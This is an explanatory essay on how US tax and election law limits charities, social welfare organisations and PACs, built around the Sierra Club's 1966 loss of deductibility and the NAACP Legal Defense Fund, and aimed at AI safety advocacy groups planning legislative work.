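# What AI safety groups can learn from the Sierra Club's 1966 loss of deductibility and from other movements

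## Charities, social welfare organisations and political committees

In the United States, a movement that wants to change the law usually works through several organisations, often under shared or allied leadership, because each type faces different legal rules. A charity can offer its donors a tax deduction, but federal law limits its lobbying and forbids it to support candidates. A social welfare organisation may lobby freely and do some election work, but its donors get no charitable deduction. Political committees exist to influence elections and must report who funds them.

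The Sierra Club, a conservation group, is the best-known case of a charity running into these limits. In June 1966 it ran newspaper advertisements opposing dams in the Grand Canyon, and a day later the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) warned that gifts to the club might no longer be deductible. Environmental, public-health and gun-policy groups have since learned to divide their work among charities, social welfare organisations and political committees. AI safety groups face the same decisions when they move from research into legislation and elections.

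### Exemption and deductibility

Charities have two tax benefits that people often confuse. Tax exemption means the organisation pays no income tax on the gifts and grants it receives, while deductibility lets donors subtract their gifts from their taxable income. Congress exempted charitable corporations from a new corporate tax in 1909 and gave donors a deduction only in 1917, as Hayward recounts in *Eternal Inconsistency*, a history of how tax law has treated advocacy groups. The exemption is now in section 501 of the tax code and the deduction in section 170.

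An organisation can be tax-exempt without its donors being able to deduct their gifts. Charities, under section 501(c)(3), have both benefits. Social welfare organisations, under section 501(c)(4), are exempt, but the IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations* confirms that gifts to them are generally not deductible as charitable contributions. Volunteer fire companies and some veterans' groups are exceptions. A business can sometimes deduct a payment to a 501(c)(4) as an ordinary business expense, though generally not the part that pays for lobbying or campaigns.

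A group can lose deductibility and still pay no income tax. Its donors lose their deductions, and the group loses income when they give less. Writers often say simply that the Sierra Club lost its tax exemption in 1966. *The Internal Revenue Code's Provisions Against Legislative Activity*, a note in the N.Y.U. Review of Law and Social Change, states more precisely that the club lost its exempt status under section 501(c)(3), on which its donors' deductions depended.

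### Lobbying and campaign intervention

The clearest definitions of lobbying are in a Treasury regulation, *§ 56.4911-2 Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* (eCFR).

Direct lobbying is communication with a legislator, a legislator's staff or another official who helps shape legislation. It must refer to specific legislation and reflect a view on it. For example, an AI safety group lobbies directly when its staff urge a senator's aide to support a bill on testing AI models before release.

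Grassroots lobbying addresses the public, and its definition adds a third element, that the message must encourage people to act. An advertisement that praises the same bill and asks readers to call their senator is grassroots lobbying. Printing the senator's telephone number or naming the undecided senators is also enough, even without an explicit request.

These elements leave a good deal of policy work outside the definition:

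- A newsletter article that recommends a bill, but does not encourage readers to do anything about it, is not grassroots lobbying. A stricter presumption covers some paid mass-media advertisements about highly publicised bills.
- A paper on the dangers of AI that takes no view on any specific proposal is not lobbying, even if the group hands it to a legislator.
- A letter to an agency about the rules it is writing under an existing statute is not lobbying. The regulation's own example concerns day-care licensing, but comments on an agency's AI testing rules would fall on the same side of the line.

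Testimony against a pending bill is direct lobbying if the group offers it on its own initiative. The regulation exempts nonpartisan analysis, as well as technical advice that a legislative committee has requested in writing. In a ballot initiative, the voters count as the legislature, so an advertisement to them is direct lobbying.

Campaign intervention, unlike lobbying, concerns candidates rather than legislation, and a charity may not do it at all. An AI safety group that endorses a candidate for Congress has intervened in a campaign, even if it did so because she promised to vote for the testing bill.

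Religious groups are challenging that ban in court. In spring 2026 a federal judge refused to approve an agreement with the IRS that would have let churches endorse candidates, according to The Christian Post's *Judge rejects IRS agreement to let pastors endorse political candidates* (2026). The Christian Century's *DOJ asks appeals court to allow churches to endorse political candidates* reports that by September the Justice Department had asked an appeals court to overturn a ruling that left the ban in place. The department told the court that it largely agrees with the religious groups, according to Accounting Today's *DOJ sides with churches in political speech case* (2026). Because the case is about churches, a secular charity would be unwise to base its plans on it.

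### How much a charity may lobby

Charities may lobby a little. Since 1934 the tax code has required that "no substantial part" of a charity's activities be attempts to influence legislation. Congress never set a figure for "substantial", and the courts have not agreed on one. The N.Y.U. note collects the rulings. In *Seasongood v. Commissioner* (1955) a federal appeals court treated less than 5% of an organisation's activities as insubstantial. In 1964 another appeals court, in *Kuper v. Commissioner*, denied a deduction for a gift to the League of Women Voters. The court accepted that the League's direct contact with legislators was insignificant, but also counted the time members had spent discussing and agreeing their positions on bills. Ten years earlier a court in Kentucky had allowed deductions for gifts to the League's Louisville branch.

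The IRS still decides whether a charity lobbies too much by looking at all the facts and circumstances, including the hours worked by paid staff and volunteers as well as the money spent. A charity that lobbies too much in a single year can lose its exemption and owe a tax of 5% of that year's lobbying spending. Managers who agreed to the spending, knowing that the charity would probably lose its exemption as a result, can owe another 5%.

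Most charities can avoid the vagueness of the substantial-part test by making the 501(h) election, which replaces the test with fixed limits on lobbying spending of at most $1 million a year. The regulation's definitions of lobbying apply to charities that make the election. A charity that remains subject to the substantial-part test is less certain what counts as lobbying, as *Kuper* shows.

### What a social welfare organisation may do

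A 501(c)(4) does not have to keep its lobbying below half of its work, though people sometimes assume it does. The IRS settled the point in *Rev. Rul. 68-656* (1968), which concerned an organisation that wanted to legalise an activity that was then illegal. The organisation circulated speeches and pamphlets, drafted legislation and presented petitions to have it introduced. The IRS ruled that it qualified because seeking legislation "germane to the organization's programs" is a permissible way to promote social welfare. Under current IRS guidance, lobbying may be a 501(c)(4)'s primary activity. An AI safety group could spend its whole budget on promoting AI bills and keep this status, provided that the bills serve its purpose and that it works for the public at large and not for a private group.

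Supporting or opposing candidates does not count as promoting social welfare, so it cannot be a social welfare organisation's primary activity. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 81-95* (1981) let an organisation that gave candidates money and services keep its exemption, because most of its work promoted social welfare. An earlier ruling had denied exemption to an organisation whose main activity was rating candidates.

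No rule fixes how much of a social welfare organisation's activity may be campaign work. Aprill (2018), in *Examining the Landscape of § 501(c)(4) Social Welfare Organizations*, records the position that it may reach 49%. That leaves very little margin, particularly since campaign work shares the allowance with anything else outside the exempt purpose, according to Chung (2024) in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*. In 2013 the IRS proposed a precise definition of candidate-related activity. It received more than 140,000 comments, of which 87% were opposed, by Hayward's account, and said it would rewrite the proposal. Campaign spending can also make an organisation liable for tax under section 527(f) of the code, even when it keeps its exemption.

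### PACs and super PACs

A group that raises or spends more than $1,000 a year to influence federal elections generally has to register with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), according to the FEC's *Types of nonconnected PACs*. A traditional political action committee (PAC) may give money directly to candidates, but contributions to and from it are subject to low limits. The FEC's *Contribution limits* for 2025–2026 lets an individual give a PAC up to $5,000 a year, and a PAC give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, or $5,000 if it qualifies as a "multicandidate" committee. A PAC with a corporate or union sponsor may ask only people associated with the sponsor for money, while an unsponsored PAC may ask the general public.

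Super PACs date from 2010. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court allowed corporations and unions to spend their own funds on elections, so long as they act independently of candidates. In *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, an appeals court then reasoned that if independent spending carries no risk of corruption, the government has no grounds to limit contributions to a committee that only spends independently. According to the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024), a super PAC may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions but may not give to candidates, and if it coordinates an advertisement with a candidate, the cost counts as a contribution. Neither super PACs nor ordinary PACs may accept money from foreign nationals or federal contractors, which rules out any AI company that holds a federal contract.

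| | Charity, 501(c)(3) | Social welfare organisation, 501(c)(4) | PAC | Super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Within limits | Unlimited, if it serves the organisation's purpose | Not its function | Not its function |
| Elections | No support for or opposition to candidates | Allowed, if not the primary activity; no gifts to federal candidates from a corporation's funds | May give to candidates, within limits | Independent spending only |
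| Who may give | Anyone, any amount | Anyone, any amount, but private foundations only for charitable work other than lobbying | Individuals, up to $5,000 a year; no company or union funds | Individuals, companies and unions, any amount |
| Charitable deduction | Yes | Generally no | No | No |
| Are donors public? | Generally no, except for private foundations | Generally no | Yes | Yes, but the original source may stay hidden |

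The last row needs some explanation. Charities must tell the IRS the names of their large donors, but only private foundations have to make that list public. Since 2020, a 501(c)(4) has reported only the amounts and kept the names in its own records, as Inside Political Law's *Reporting Donors Names to IRS No Longer Required for Certain Nonprofits* (2020) explains. PACs and super PACs file public reports with the FEC, but when a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the report may name only the 501(c)(4). The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that the original source of the money does not necessarily appear.

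### What a $1 million gift costs the donor

Suppose a donor has an adjusted gross income (roughly, income before most deductions) of $10 million in 2026 and makes a single cash gift of $1 million. The donor pays the top federal rate of 37% and already itemises deductions. *Changes to Charitable Giving Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (Kraschel and York, 2025) describes the rules that now apply.

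If the gift goes to a charity, the first 0.5% of income, here $50,000, earns no deduction, which leaves $950,000 to deduct. A new cap limits the value of each deducted dollar to 35 cents for people in the top bracket, so the donor saves $332,500 in federal income tax and the gift costs $667,500. (Deductions for cash gifts are also capped at 60% of income, but this gift is far below that limit.) If the same gift goes to a 501(c)(4), the donor saves no tax and the gift costs the full $1 million.

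For an after-tax cost of $667,500, a donor can give $1 million to a charity or $667,500 to a 501(c)(4), so the charity gets about 50% more. In 2025, before the floor and the cap took effect, the $1 million gift would have cost the donor $630,000, so the new rules have slightly reduced the charity's advantage.

The tax saving depends on the donor. Someone with an income of $200 million who gives only $1 million gets no deduction, because the gift doesn't exceed the floor, while a donor whose other gifts have already passed the floor saves $350,000 on the same gift. Deductibility makes little difference to small donors. Kraschel and York report an estimate that nearly 86% of taxpayers will take the standard deduction in 2026, and these taxpayers can deduct at most $1,000 of gifts each. A group funded by small membership payments can therefore do without deductibility much more easily than one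 with a few wealthy backers.

Gifts to a 501(c)(4) have some tax advantages. A donor who gives shares that have risen in value generally pays no capital gains tax on the rise, according to Arnold & Porter's *Donations of Appreciated Stock to Social Welfare* (2016). Congress also exempted these gifts from gift tax in December 2015. The IRS had maintained that the tax applied, a position that Caplin & Drysdale's *The Gift Tax and Contributions to Section 501(c)(4) Organizations* considered open to challenge. But a gift of shares to a charity avoids both taxes and is also deductible.

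### Why private foundations mostly fund charities

A private foundation is a 501(c)(3) that typically gets its money from one person, family or company and makes grants to others. It faces tighter rules than an ordinary charity. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying by private foundations* describes a 20% tax on any amount a foundation spends on lobbying, and a further tax of up to 100% if the foundation does not try to recover the money.

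Foundations can lawfully get around this by making grants to charities. Under the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a foundation may give general support to a charity that lobbies if it does not earmark the grant for lobbying. The charity may later use the money to lobby, within its own limits, and the foundation owes no tax. Under the IRS's *Specific project grants*, a foundation may also fund a specific project, up to the amount of the project's non-lobbying budget. If a charity budgets $500,000 for an AI testing project, including $100,000 for lobbying, one foundation can safely give $400,000.

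A private foundation can legally make grants to a 501(c)(4), but the process is awkward because the foundation must take on "expenditure responsibility". Alliance for Justice's *Can a Private Foundation Make a Grant to a Non-Public Charity?* (2024) lists the steps. The foundation looks into the recipient's managers and its record with earlier grants, and both sides sign an agreement that bars spending the money on lobbying, voter registration drives or elections. The recipient then reports on its spending, and the foundation reports the grant to the IRS. The IRS's *Grants to noncharitable organizations* adds that the recipient must keep the money in a separate fund for charitable purposes.

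Even after the paperwork, the 501(c)(4) cannot spend the money on lobbying, which is usually the reason it exists. A general support grant to a charity is simpler to make and can end up paying for some lobbying. An AI safety group that depends on foundations will therefore find it easiest to begin as a charity. It will need individual donors, who get no deduction for their gifts, to pay for most of the work a 501(c)(4) exists to do.

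## How the Sierra Club lost deductibility, 1966 to 1968

The Sierra Club was a charity when it opposed the Grand Canyon dams. Its leaders had set up a second charity, the Sierra Club Foundation, in 1960 because they worried that the club's political work would eventually lose its donors their deductions. The foundation's *History* gives its chartered purpose as "furthering the principles of the Sierra Club".

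The Foundation was to raise deductible gifts and spend them on charitable work other than lobbying. Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog, describes the Foundation as a precaution in *IRS Revokes Sierra Club's (c)(3) Status, in 1966*, which draws on Michael P. Cohen's 1988 history of the club. The club kept its charitable status and went on lobbying.

### The advertisements

The dams were part of a bill, H.R. 4671, to bring Colorado River water to central Arizona. The federal government would build two hydroelectric dams in the Grand Canyon and sell the power to help pay for the project.

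Sierra Club (1966) set out the objections to the dams in the July–August issue of the club's *Bulletin*. The reservoir behind Bridge Canyon dam would be 93 miles long and reach 13 miles into Grand Canyon National Park. Marble Gorge dam would flood another 40 miles of the canyon. The water would be up to 650 feet deep in a canyon a mile deep, so most of the walls would stay dry, but the club argued that the river and its inner gorge mattered most. It also pointed out that neither dam would carry water to Arizona. That water would come from Lake Havasu, an existing reservoir far downstream.

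On 9 June 1966 the club ran full-page advertisements in the New York Times and the Washington Post. One headline read "Now Only You Can Save Grand Canyon From Being Flooded—For Profit". The advertisements carried coupons for readers to cut out and post to the President, the Interior Secretary, the chairman of the House Interior Committee and their own representatives and senators. (Accounts differ on the number of advertisements. The Wall Street Journal counted two at the time, while the Foundation's history counts four.)

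The coupons mattered legally because, under the Treasury's regulation, an organisation was trying to influence legislation if it urged the public to contact legislators to support or oppose a bill. Judge Barrett (1972), in *Christian Echoes National Ministry, Inc. v. United States of America*, quotes this rule and applies it to a ministry's activities in the 1960s. The club's coupons fitted the rule exactly, and they would count as grassroots lobbying under today's definition too. The club could hardly deny that it had lobbied, so its defence had to be that lobbying was not a "substantial part" of what it did.

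Congressman Morris Udall of Arizona, who had introduced the bill along with 36 colleagues, attacked the advertisements in the House the same day. He said he had seldom seen "a more distorted and flagrant hatchet job". He complained that readers would mistake a photograph of the Grand Canyon for one of the national park, which covers only part of the canyon. He also denied that the water level in the reservoirs would rise and fall. The club replied that, by the government's own figures, the level would vary by four feet in one reservoir and ten in the other.

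Some people in the club also had doubts. Richard Leonard, a former president, thought the advertisements were farfetched, according to Michael Cohen's history. But their fairness did not affect the tax question, because an appeal to write to Congress is lobbying whether it is accurate or misleading.

### The letter of 10 June

The IRS's San Francisco office responded within 24 hours. A federal marshal delivered its letter at four in the afternoon. The club's executive director, David Brower, told the New York Times that this was "for dramatic effect, I suppose". The letter warned that from that date the IRS might rule gifts to the club non-deductible.

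The IRS told the club that any loss of deductibility would run from 10 June, even if the ruling came months later. This starting date did more harm than the threat of an investigation. Previously, gifts made while the IRS investigated a complaint had stayed deductible whatever it decided, as Alan Otten explained in the Wall Street Journal that July.

Suppose a donor with a marginal tax rate of 50% was considering a $10,000 gift to the club in July 1966. Under the old procedure, the gift would have cost $5,000 after tax, whatever the IRS eventually found. Under the new one, it would cost $5,000 if the IRS cleared the club and $10,000 if it did not, and the donor could not know which. A cautious donor would wait or give to another charity. A New York Times editorial on 17 June predicted that most contributions would stop until the IRS confirmed the club's status, "if ever", and compared the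 procedure to punishing someone before establishing guilt.

The club called the backdating unprecedented. It admitted the letter had injured it, but said it would go on defending the canyon at least as vigorously as before. Congressman John Tunney of California soon introduced a bill to stop conservation groups from losing their exempt status over attempts to influence legislation. The commentator Cecil Brown told viewers of a Los Angeles educational station that the IRS could do the same to the National Audubon Society, the Wilderness Society and many other groups that depended on deductible gifts. Brown thought a conservation group would have to fall silent as soon as somebody introduced a bill, which is when the danger to a landscape is greatest.

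### Why a small advertising bill did not settle the matter

The club replied to the IRS that the advertisements had cost less than 1% of its budget for 1966. This appeared to be a good defence, since the figure was well below the 5% in *Seasongood*.

But the figure covered only the advertisements, and the IRS had to judge all of the club's lobbying. The same *Bulletin* reports that at its May meeting the board had backed bills in Congress on the Hudson River, the Long Island wetlands and a larger Grand Canyon National Park. The board had also urged the California legislature to re-examine the state's forestry law. The *Bulletin* itself, which every member's dues helped pay for, carried a long question-and-answer article opposing H.R. 4671.

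Measuring lobbying as a share of the budget also leaves out unpaid work, and the club depended heavily on volunteers. If the IRS counted members' discussions of bills, as the court in *Kuper* had done two years earlier, meetings that cost almost nothing could count for more than a full-page advertisement in the New York Times.

The courts also did not agree that a percentage was the right test. In *Krohn v. United States* (1965), a federal court in Colorado had weighed an organisation's political activities against its objectives and circumstances. Barrett followed that approach in 1972 and rejected a percentage test because it "obscures the complexity" of the judgement. That ruling came too late to affect the club, but the test was already uncertain in 1966. The 501(h) election, which would have let the club rely on spending figures, did not yet exist.

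### The ruling and the new status

The IRS examined the club's activities and finances for about six months. In December 1966 it notified the club that its lobbying was substantial and went beyond what a charity may do. According to Michael Cohen, nobody in the club was surprised.

In 1968 the club became a social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4), which let it lobby freely but not receive tax-deductible gifts. The Foundation's history describes a two-year legal battle, so the club probably contested the December finding until 1968. In 1976 Congress barred charities that later lost their status for lobbying from making the same switch.

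The Foundation, set up in 1960 as a precaution, now became the club's fiscal sponsor, a charity that accepts deductible gifts and passes the money on for suitable projects run by another organisation. It could pay for the club's public education and related charitable work, but the club had to find other money for its lobbying.

Michael McCloskey, who took over from Brower as head of the staff in 1969, recalls in *Taking Over as Environmentalism Takes Off* (2005) that the club testified before committees of Congress nineteen times in one six-week period that year. It also repeatedly urged its members to write to their legislators. Under the club's new status, McCloskey could do all this without asking whether it had become a "substantial part" of the club's work.

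### Who prompted the letter?

A headline in the club's *Bulletin* called the IRS a "political weapon" against the club and the canyon. Critics suspected a political motive mostly because the IRS had acted so quickly. IRS spokesmen called the letter routine, but Otten described it as an extraordinary departure from the agency's "snail's-pace tradition". He asked whether the IRS would have moved as fast against a group that had advertised in favour of the administration's bill. The New York Times said the action looked "suspiciously like harassment and intimidation".

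The club also passed on more specific reports, which it called "unverified and probably unverifiable", that a leading supporter of the dams in Congress had contacted a Treasury official as soon as the advertisements appeared. It did not name the congressman there, but elsewhere in the issue it placed Udall's speech directly between the advertisements and the IRS's action, so readers could easily infer that it meant him. The speech shows that Udall was angry, but the passages the club quoted are about the accuracy of the advertisements, not the club's taxes.

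Other officials were certainly trying to keep the club's views from the public. On 20 June the superintendent of Yosemite National Park asked the park's concession company to stop showing a Sierra Club film about Glen Canyon. The club's president, George Marshall, protested in a telegram that the superintendent had done so because the film contradicted Interior Department policy. The New York Times accused Interior Secretary Stewart Udall, Morris Udall's brother, of silencing agencies in his department that could have made a factual case against the dams. These episodes make political pressure on the club more believable, but the IRS belongs to the Treasury, and neither episode shows the Interior Department influencing it.

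Sheldon Cohen, the Commissioner of Internal Revenue (not the historian of the same surname), rejected the charge. He told the press that the law gave the IRS no alternative and that the club's position on the dams had nothing to do with the letter. He said the IRS would try to move faster in all cases from then on. The New York Times editorial gives this some support, since it described a new procedure and called the club the first organisation affected by it. But a new procedure is hard to reconcile with the spokesmen's claim that the letter was routine. The policy's first known use also came one day after the club attacked an administration bill, which raises suspicion even if officials had planned the policy earlier.

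Two years later, IRS commissioner Cohen said in an interview for the Lyndon B. Johnson Library that he knew of no case the IRS had pursued "one way or the other because of White House intervention" (Cohen 1968, *Oral History Transcript*). He recalled that President Johnson had told him to send anyone on the White House staff who asked about a tax matter back to the President. Cohen also said that when Johnson himself asked him to move an IRS office, he resisted because the move would look political.

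This is useful evidence about the White House, though Cohen had done legal work for the Johnsons before the President appointed him. It doesn't address the club's allegation, which was about a congressman and the Treasury. Cohen did not discuss the Sierra Club, but that means little because, as he noted, the law forbade him to disclose tax cases. He did brief Johnson in person on 10 June 1966, the day the letter arrived, but the subject was wiretapping by IRS agents.

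Some of Cohen's remarks about ordinary IRS practice make the letter look stranger. Asked about a woman who claimed to have found an IRS slip under her door, he replied that the IRS "wouldn't hand deliver anything anyway". He also argued that nobody could order a vindictive audit without dozens of employees finding out, since someone would have to fetch the tax return from a warehouse. That may be true of an audit, but a warning letter to a charity required only an instruction to one local office, with no tax return to fetch.

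The best evidence that the IRS also enforced the lobbying rule against groups outside conservation and the political left is the case of Christian Echoes National Ministry, an Oklahoma organisation that the evangelist Billy James Hargis had founded to oppose communism, socialism and political liberalism. On 22 September 1966, between the Sierra Club's warning letter and the ruling against the club, the IRS notified the ministry that it was revoking the ministry's exemption. The IRS said that the ministry did not operate exclusively for exempt purposes, had lobbied substantially, and had intervened in election campaigns.

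The comparison helps Commissioner Cohen less than it seems to, because the ministry also opposed the administration. It had attacked Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, and its convention had endorsed Barry Goldwater, Johnson's opponent in 1964. The ministry's case also moved much more slowly than the Sierra Club's. The IRS's national office asked for a re-examination of the ministry in 1962 and 1963, and overruled the agents who carried it out when they recommended no change. The ministry received a first letter in November 1964, which told it of its right to protest, and it filed a formal protest the following June. The IRS sent the notice of revocation fifteen months later.

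A trial judge later found that the government had singled out the ministry from organisations doing similar things, but in 1972 the appeals court sided with the government on lobbying, campaign intervention and religious freedom.

Records published by the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry of the mid-1970s into the intelligence agencies, show that the IRS began a special examination of 25 selected organisations in 1963 and had mostly completed it by 1966. Cohen reported that he had decided to wind the project down and return such examinations to normal channels. That decision counts in his favour as an administrator, but the project shows that the IRS of the 1960s sometimes chose its targets outside those channels.

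The historian Byron Pearson, who has written the most sceptical account of the club's campaign, nevertheless accepts that the IRS was acting for others. According to Big Think's summary of his research, the agency moved against the club at the behest of government officials, whom the summary does not name. A complaint from a supporter of the dams is the most likely explanation for a hand-delivered letter within a day, but nobody has proven who complained, and there is no good evidence of an order from the White House. The source of the complaint also does not determine whether the IRS was right about the law. Even a spiteful complaint could have drawn its attention to a real breach, and the coupons gave it a lawful reason to investigate.

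### Did the action backfire?

In the usual telling, the IRS tried to punish the club and made it stronger. Michael Cohen calls the action "a backfire of colossal proportions" that turned a conservation issue into one of civil rights. Tom Turner, an editor at the environmental groups Friends of the Earth and Earthjustice, says in a film excerpt on PBS that people might have had no opinion of the Sierra Club, but they had one of the IRS. The club reported a "torrent of favorable publicity" within weeks.

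All of this comes from the club and its friends (Sierra Club Books published Michael Cohen's history), so the membership figures are a better test. The club had 40,000 members in June 1966, according to Cecil Brown's broadcast. It had 79,000 by February 1969, when McCloskey took over, and 131,000 by the end of 1971.

The IRS was not responsible for the whole rise in membership. McCloskey attributes the surge after 1969 largely to the "explosion" of media coverage before the first Earth Day, in April 1970. That coverage accounts for much of the growth from 79,000 to 131,000 members, but not for the net gain of 39,000 between June 1966 and February 1969.

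Membership almost doubled in those 32 months, which works out at about 29% a year. McCloskey gives growth rates of 23% for 1969, nearly 30% for 1970 and 23% for 1971, so the club was growing about as fast before the Earth Day boom as during it. (His figures do not quite agree with each other. Those rates would have taken 79,000 members to about 155,000 by the end of 1971. If the rates and the final total are right, the club began 1969 with about 67,000 members, and its growth since June 1966 had been closer to 22% a year.)

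The IRS's letter may not explain much of the club's growth before Earth Day. Membership had been rising throughout the 1960s, and McCloskey found it hard to say why, since the club had no organised recruitment programme and most members simply wrote in and asked to join. In May 1966, a month before the letter, the board had also created a cheap membership for students aged 12 to 25, just as student activism was spreading. The campaign against the dams was also attracting attention independently of the letter. The letter probably brought in many new members, but nobody can separate them from those who would have joined anyway.

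There is even less evidence on gifts. Michael Cohen writes that the IRS cut off "large gifts and bequests" and that many smaller contributions made up for them. Capital Research Center, which quotes him, gives no totals for either kind of gift.

Regular dues in 1966 were $9 a year, so 39,000 extra members would have brought in about $350,000 a year if they had all paid that rate, and less if some joined at student or family rates. Few of them would have missed the deduction, because a member with a 20% tax rate would have lost only $1.80 even if the whole $9 had been deductible. Someone planning to give $50,000 had far more at stake and could give to the Foundation instead.

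Despite its new members, the club was carrying substantial debt when McCloskey took over in 1969, and its income from books then collapsed for a while. He credits the growth in membership and dues with keeping it solvent. So the backfire story is partly right. The club lost large donors but gained dues-paying members and survived, and a separate charity was ready to receive the large gifts it could no longer attract. It also had a famous canyon to defend and an unpopular opponent, advantages that an AI safety group in the same position might lack.

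### What defeated the dams

The dams were never built, and the IRS may have helped save the canyon by making the club's case famous. *An Analysis of the Rhetoric of Agitation and Control* (Wilson, 1974), a master's thesis on the campaign, comes close to this view. It places the turning point when the club used public audiences to pressure the government, and lists the government's attempts at suppression among the reasons for the club's success.

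Pearson gives Senator Henry Jackson of Washington State most of the credit for stopping the dams. According to a review in National Parks Traveler, Pearson's 2019 book argues that Stewart Udall dropped the dams because he needed Jackson's support, not because public pressure forced him to. Jackson led the Senate's Interior Committee, which had to approve the bill. His state lies on the Columbia River, and supporters of the bill hoped eventually to bring Columbia water to the dry Southwest. Revenue from the Grand Canyon dams was to help pay for that, so dropping the dams eliminated that source of funding.

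The essay *Myths of Power* (2019) gives a good reason to doubt that Jackson's opposition was the whole explanation for Udall giving up the dams. If Udall had only wanted to satisfy Jackson, he could have kept one or both dams and written into the bill that their revenue must stay in the Colorado Basin or go to the Treasury. He gave up both, which suggests that the dams had become a liability in themselves. This argument is not conclusive, because a later Congress could have lifted such a restriction and Jackson might not have trusted it.

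Udall's first offer suggests that both kinds of pressure mattered. In late June 1966, about three weeks after the advertisements, he hinted that winning enough support for the rest of the bill might require giving up Bridge Canyon dam and the plan to import water. Dropping the imports would please Jackson's region, and dropping the dam, which reached into the national park, would meet the conservationists' objection. The club refused to accept even one dam.

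The dams were also easy to give up because the Arizona project did not need them. Floyd Dominy, who ran the Bureau of Reclamation and wanted the dams built, had testified that the project could pay for itself without either one and still have about $100 million left over after 50 years. Other sources of electricity were available too, and the club pointed to an already licensed coal-fired plant in southern Utah with nearly two and a half times the dams' combined capacity. The government eventually replaced the dams in its plans with a coal plant, and Congress approved the project without them in 1968.

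Public opinion still mattered, even on Pearson's evidence. Pearson (2012) describes sacks of letters from ordinary citizens, most of them opposed to the dams, and likens the campaign to a national referendum on conservation. He also counts the club's publicity among the causes of the outcome. By 1966 *Life* and *Reader's Digest* had covered the subject too, so the canyon already had national attention. The IRS's letter added to that attention, but the dams might well have failed without the letter, because they had a powerful opponent in the Senate and coal was a cheaper alternative.

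## Creating the second organisation before a challenge comes

When the IRS's letter arrived, the Sierra Club already had the Sierra Club Foundation to receive large gifts. *The Internal Revenue Code's Provisions Against Legislative Activity* reports that gifts to the club itself fell at once by $5,000 a week. If the fall lasted until the ruling in December, the club lost about $130,000, or nearly 9% of its 1965 spending.

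A group that waits for such a letter has to find directors, incorporate and apply to the IRS while its donors are leaving. Even an undisputed application can take months. Taxation With Representation, a small lobby on federal tax policy, applied for 501(c)(4) status in August 1970 and received it five months later, according to the Fourth Circuit's *Taxation with Representation v. United States of America* (1978).

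The letter is also likely to come when a group is campaigning hardest and has the least time to reorganise, because that is when it attracts complaints. The N.Y.U. note quotes an IRS district commissioner on the Sierra Club's advertisements: "This was so open, so crass that we had to take notice." He thought the agency would probably not have singled out the club if it had not run them.

### The NAACP started with lobbying and added a charity

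The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), founded in 1909 to fight racial discrimination, was a lobbying group long before it had a charity. The IRS refused in 1925 to let donors deduct their gifts to it. It refused again in 1934 and 1938 because it considered the association's agenda political, according to BlackPast's *NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund (1940- )*.

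The NAACP wanted to pay for a long series of lawsuits against segregation, which a charity could bring because suing is not lobbying. In 1939 its board decided to create the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, and seven of its leaders incorporated the Fund in March 1940. The Treasury granted the Fund charitable status the same year.

At first the two organisations were barely separate in practice. Thurgood Marshall ran the Fund and was the NAACP's special counsel. The NAACP's executive secretary sat on the Fund's board, and the Fund's staff worked in the NAACP's headquarters. The budgets were separate, but the Library of Congress's *NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund Records* calls the separation "little more than a technicality". The IRS kept questioning the separation, and in December 1952 the Fund moved to an office about three blocks away, partly to placate the agency.

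The arrangement was loose, but it let the movement pay for its most important case with deductible gifts. According to a history by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (1979), the Fund paid all the expenses of *Brown v. Board of Education*, in which the Supreme Court ruled school segregation unconstitutional in 1954.

The serious challenge came after that victory, in 1956 and 1957, when Southern politicians who opposed integration attacked the Fund's tax status because of its closeness to the NAACP. The Civil Rights Movement Archive's *NAACP Legal Department*, an account by veterans of the movement, reports that Senator Harry Byrd of Virginia pressed the IRS to investigate. Byrd was a segregationist and chaired the Senate committee that oversaw the agency.

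Whatever its motive, the IRS had a legal argument that shared directors and staff allowed an organisation without charitable status to influence one that had it, as Jack Greenberg, who later ran the Fund, explains in *NAACP Legal Defense & Educational Fund*. The two boards agreed to separate in late 1956. In May 1957, after long negotiations with the IRS, the Fund resolved that nobody could serve on both boards or both staffs. The investigation continued for several years, but the threat to the Fund's status had mostly passed.

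The Fund could settle with the IRS by changing its board because it had been a separate corporation for 17 years, with its own money and a programme of lawsuits. The Sierra Club could not have done the same in 1966, because the club itself had lobbied and replacing its directors would not have undone that.

The separation also helped against an attack unrelated to tax. Alabama obtained an injunction that shut the NAACP out of the state for several years, but the Fund, as a separate legal body, kept handling cases there, including some for Martin Luther King.

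As a result, the NAACP lost its legal programme, which in effect passed to the Fund. Robert Carter, one of the Fund's senior lawyers, left to become the NAACP's general counsel, and the NAACP later rebuilt a legal department under him. In the late 1960s it also had to create a new fund to receive deductible gifts, because it no longer controlled the old one.

Some NAACP officials came to suspect that the Fund was receiving gifts meant for the association. By 1979 the Fund was issuing a ten-page statement on how the two were related and who had done what in *Brown*. (That statement is also the source for much of this history, and the Fund had an interest in stressing its independence.)

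### Groups that began around 1970

David Brower, who was running the Sierra Club when the IRS's letter came, left in 1969. He founded Friends of the Earth that September, according to SNAC, a database of archival records. The new group lobbied openly. *The Environmental Complex*, a critical study from the Heritage Foundation, describes it as "not tax-exempt", which probably means its donors got no deduction, and says it drew crucial support from a related organisation. Brower therefore ended up with much the same pair of organisations as the Sierra Club, but he put the lobbying outside the charity from the beginning.

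The League of Conservation Voters followed in 1970, to work on elections. Dykstra's *A League of their own* reports that Marion Edey, an aide to a Long Island congressman, founded it with Brower's advice and encouragement. SNAC describes the League as a spin-off by the Washington staff of Friends of the Earth. But doc.surf's *League of Conservation Voters*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, reports that Edey set it up as an independent political committee because election law barred a corporation such as Friends of the Earth from owning it. The accounts are consistent if the League grew out of Friends of the Earth's circle but never legally belonged to it.

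Election law was therefore another reason, besides tax, to form a separate organisation. Under the Federal Corrupt Practices Act of the time, the League could not have been a subsidiary even of a group without charitable status. The Supreme Court has since allowed corporations to spend independently on elections, so a founder in Edey's position would have more choice today.

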